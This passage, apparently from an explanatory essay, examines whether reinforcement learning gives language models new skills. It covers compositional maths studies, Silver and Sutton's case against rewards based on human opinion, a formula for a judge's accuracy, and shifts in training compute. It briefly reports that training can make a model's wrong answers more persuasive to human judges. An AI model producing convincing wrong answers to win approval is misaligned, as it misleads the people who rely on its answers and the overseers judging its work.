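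*Composition-RL* (2026) applied this to ordinary maths problems by joining them in pairs, so that the model needed the answer to the first problem to solve the second. It then tested the models on chains of three. Compared with reinforcement learning on single problems, training on pairs raised average accuracy from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter one.

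The base model might also have solved these chains if given enough tries. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* tests this possibility with a model trained from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so that the researchers knew everything in its training data. After reinforcement learning with a reward only for the correct final answer, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more tries.

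#### Methods the model never discovers

Reinforcement learning can also fail to find an obviously useful method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic in which scrambled symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In each problem, the model had to either apply a series of steps to a starting value or, given the final value, find the starting one.

The researchers used SFT to teach copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to work forwards, to work backwards, or to pick either method at random. All three solved about 80% of short problems. The researchers then trained each model on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The model that knew both methods learned which to use and solved at least 95% of problems of either type. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only one at about 50%.

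Neither of the single-method models learned the other method, although it would have earned them more reward. The experiment used one small model and at most 1,000 training steps, so a longer run might have turned out differently. The result still shows how much the outcome of reinforcement learning can depend on what a model learned beforehand.

#### The dispute in 2026

By late 2026, researchers disagreed more about what counts as a new skill than about what happens in training. Most of the evidence is consistent with reinforcement learning selecting, improving and combining things a model can already do. Yuan and colleagues call a reliable new combination a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues call it an improvement to an existing skill. The second, stricter standard is hard to apply consistently, because under it a mathematician who proves a theorem from familiar steps would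 not have shown a new skill either.

Recent work on what changes inside the models tends to support elicitation, the view that training draws out skills a model already has. In November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* concluded that training with machine-checked rewards changes a model's final choice of output but not how it represents errors in arithmetic. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that they could compress the changes from such training almost 15,000-fold and still keep 84% to 97% of the trained models' accuracy.

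A small change to the weights isn't necessarily trivial, though. To get their compact version, Zhu and colleagues first trained a full-sized model, then trained a smaller set of changes to copy it. Finding the improvement may have required far more adjustable parameters than storing it does. They also proved that the improvement extends to new problems of the same kind, with accuracy guaranteed to be 9% to 51% above the base model's.

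None of these studies used human preferences as the reward, so they don't show that RLHF can build new combinations of skills. Doing so with RLHF would probably be harder, because a program can distinguish a correct three-step result from one with an error in the middle, but a reward model may score both highly. Researchers could test this by repeating Yuan and colleagues' experiment with a reward model trained on people's comparisons instead of the checker.

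### Whether human judgement limits ability

The best-known argument for leaving people out of training comes from the game of Go. The first versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games before they practised against themselves. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, with the rules deciding who had won. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

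David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton extended the argument to language models in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that if the reward is a person's opinion of an answer, the system can't discover a strategy the person fails to appreciate. They want AI systems to learn mainly from the measured consequences of their actions.

AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can learn without human examples, but it provides little evidence about learning from human judgement. Neither it nor the earlier AlphaGo learned from people's ratings, and the two also differed in design. The backflipping robot is a closer comparison, because it learned from human judgements to do something its judges could not have demonstrated. Learning from people's judgement limits a system to what they can recognise, which is often well beyond what they can do themselves.

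The earlier example of a judge choosing between two answers shows where that limit lies. Let $p$ be the model's share of correct answers, and $q$ the chance that the judge picks the correct answer from one right and one wrong. If the model learns to perform at the level of the chosen answers, each round changes its share of correct answers by

$$p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

The formula doesn't include the judge's own ability to answer the questions. But once wrong answers are as convincing as right ones, $q$ is 50% and the model stops improving. If $q$ falls below 50%, training makes the model worse. Training itself can lower $q$, because better answers are harder to compare and, as Wen and colleagues found, wrong answers can become more persuasive.

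It also matters whether people judge a plan or its result. An amateur who can't tell a brilliant Go move from a blunder can still count the score at the end of the game. Silver and Sutton accept feedback of this kind. In their example, someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Their objection therefore applies most strongly when people judge a plan before anyone has seen how it works out. Developers can't always wait for the result, as with pension advice.

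### Where people are still needed

Developers have moved most of their computing power to reinforcement learning. Lambert compares how long three models spent on it with how long they spent on their initial training:

| Model | Initial training, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
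| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

The figures for Inkling 2 Small are partly estimates. GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of the actual calculation, because the chips spend much of that time generating attempts, when they run less efficiently. The trend is still clear. Lambert also cites an estimate that initial training fell from 67% to 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power between early 2024 and late 2026, while later training rose from 5% to 55%.

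This spending shows that developers find reinforcement learning worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the training creates new abilities, since making an existing ability reliable is valuable too. The most impressive results can't settle the question either. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Claude's abilities evidently extend beyond what people had already worked out. But we can't tell from the proof which stage of training made that possible, and Alpöge had guided the approach.

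A computer could check every step of that proof, which isn't true of most work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If machine-checked rewards are part of the reason, spending more on them will widen the gap.

Human feedback has the fewest alternatives in open-ended tasks. A program can check a pupil's answer or compare a drug dose with a table, but it can't tell whether an explanation would make sense to a confused pupil or whether a frightened patient would follow the advice. Eldercare, teaching and clinical support, the fields in which Liu expected RLHF to make AI more adaptable, all depend heavily on judgements like these. Experts can write criteria that let a model make some of these judgements, but somebody still has to decide which criteria to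 include.

Many jobs need both kinds of reward. Unit tests can show that a program works, but a programmer has to judge whether colleagues will be able to maintain it. Developers depend most on human judges for open-ended work because it often lacks an independent test. For the same reason, such work is where judges are most easily misled by a persuasive wrong answer.
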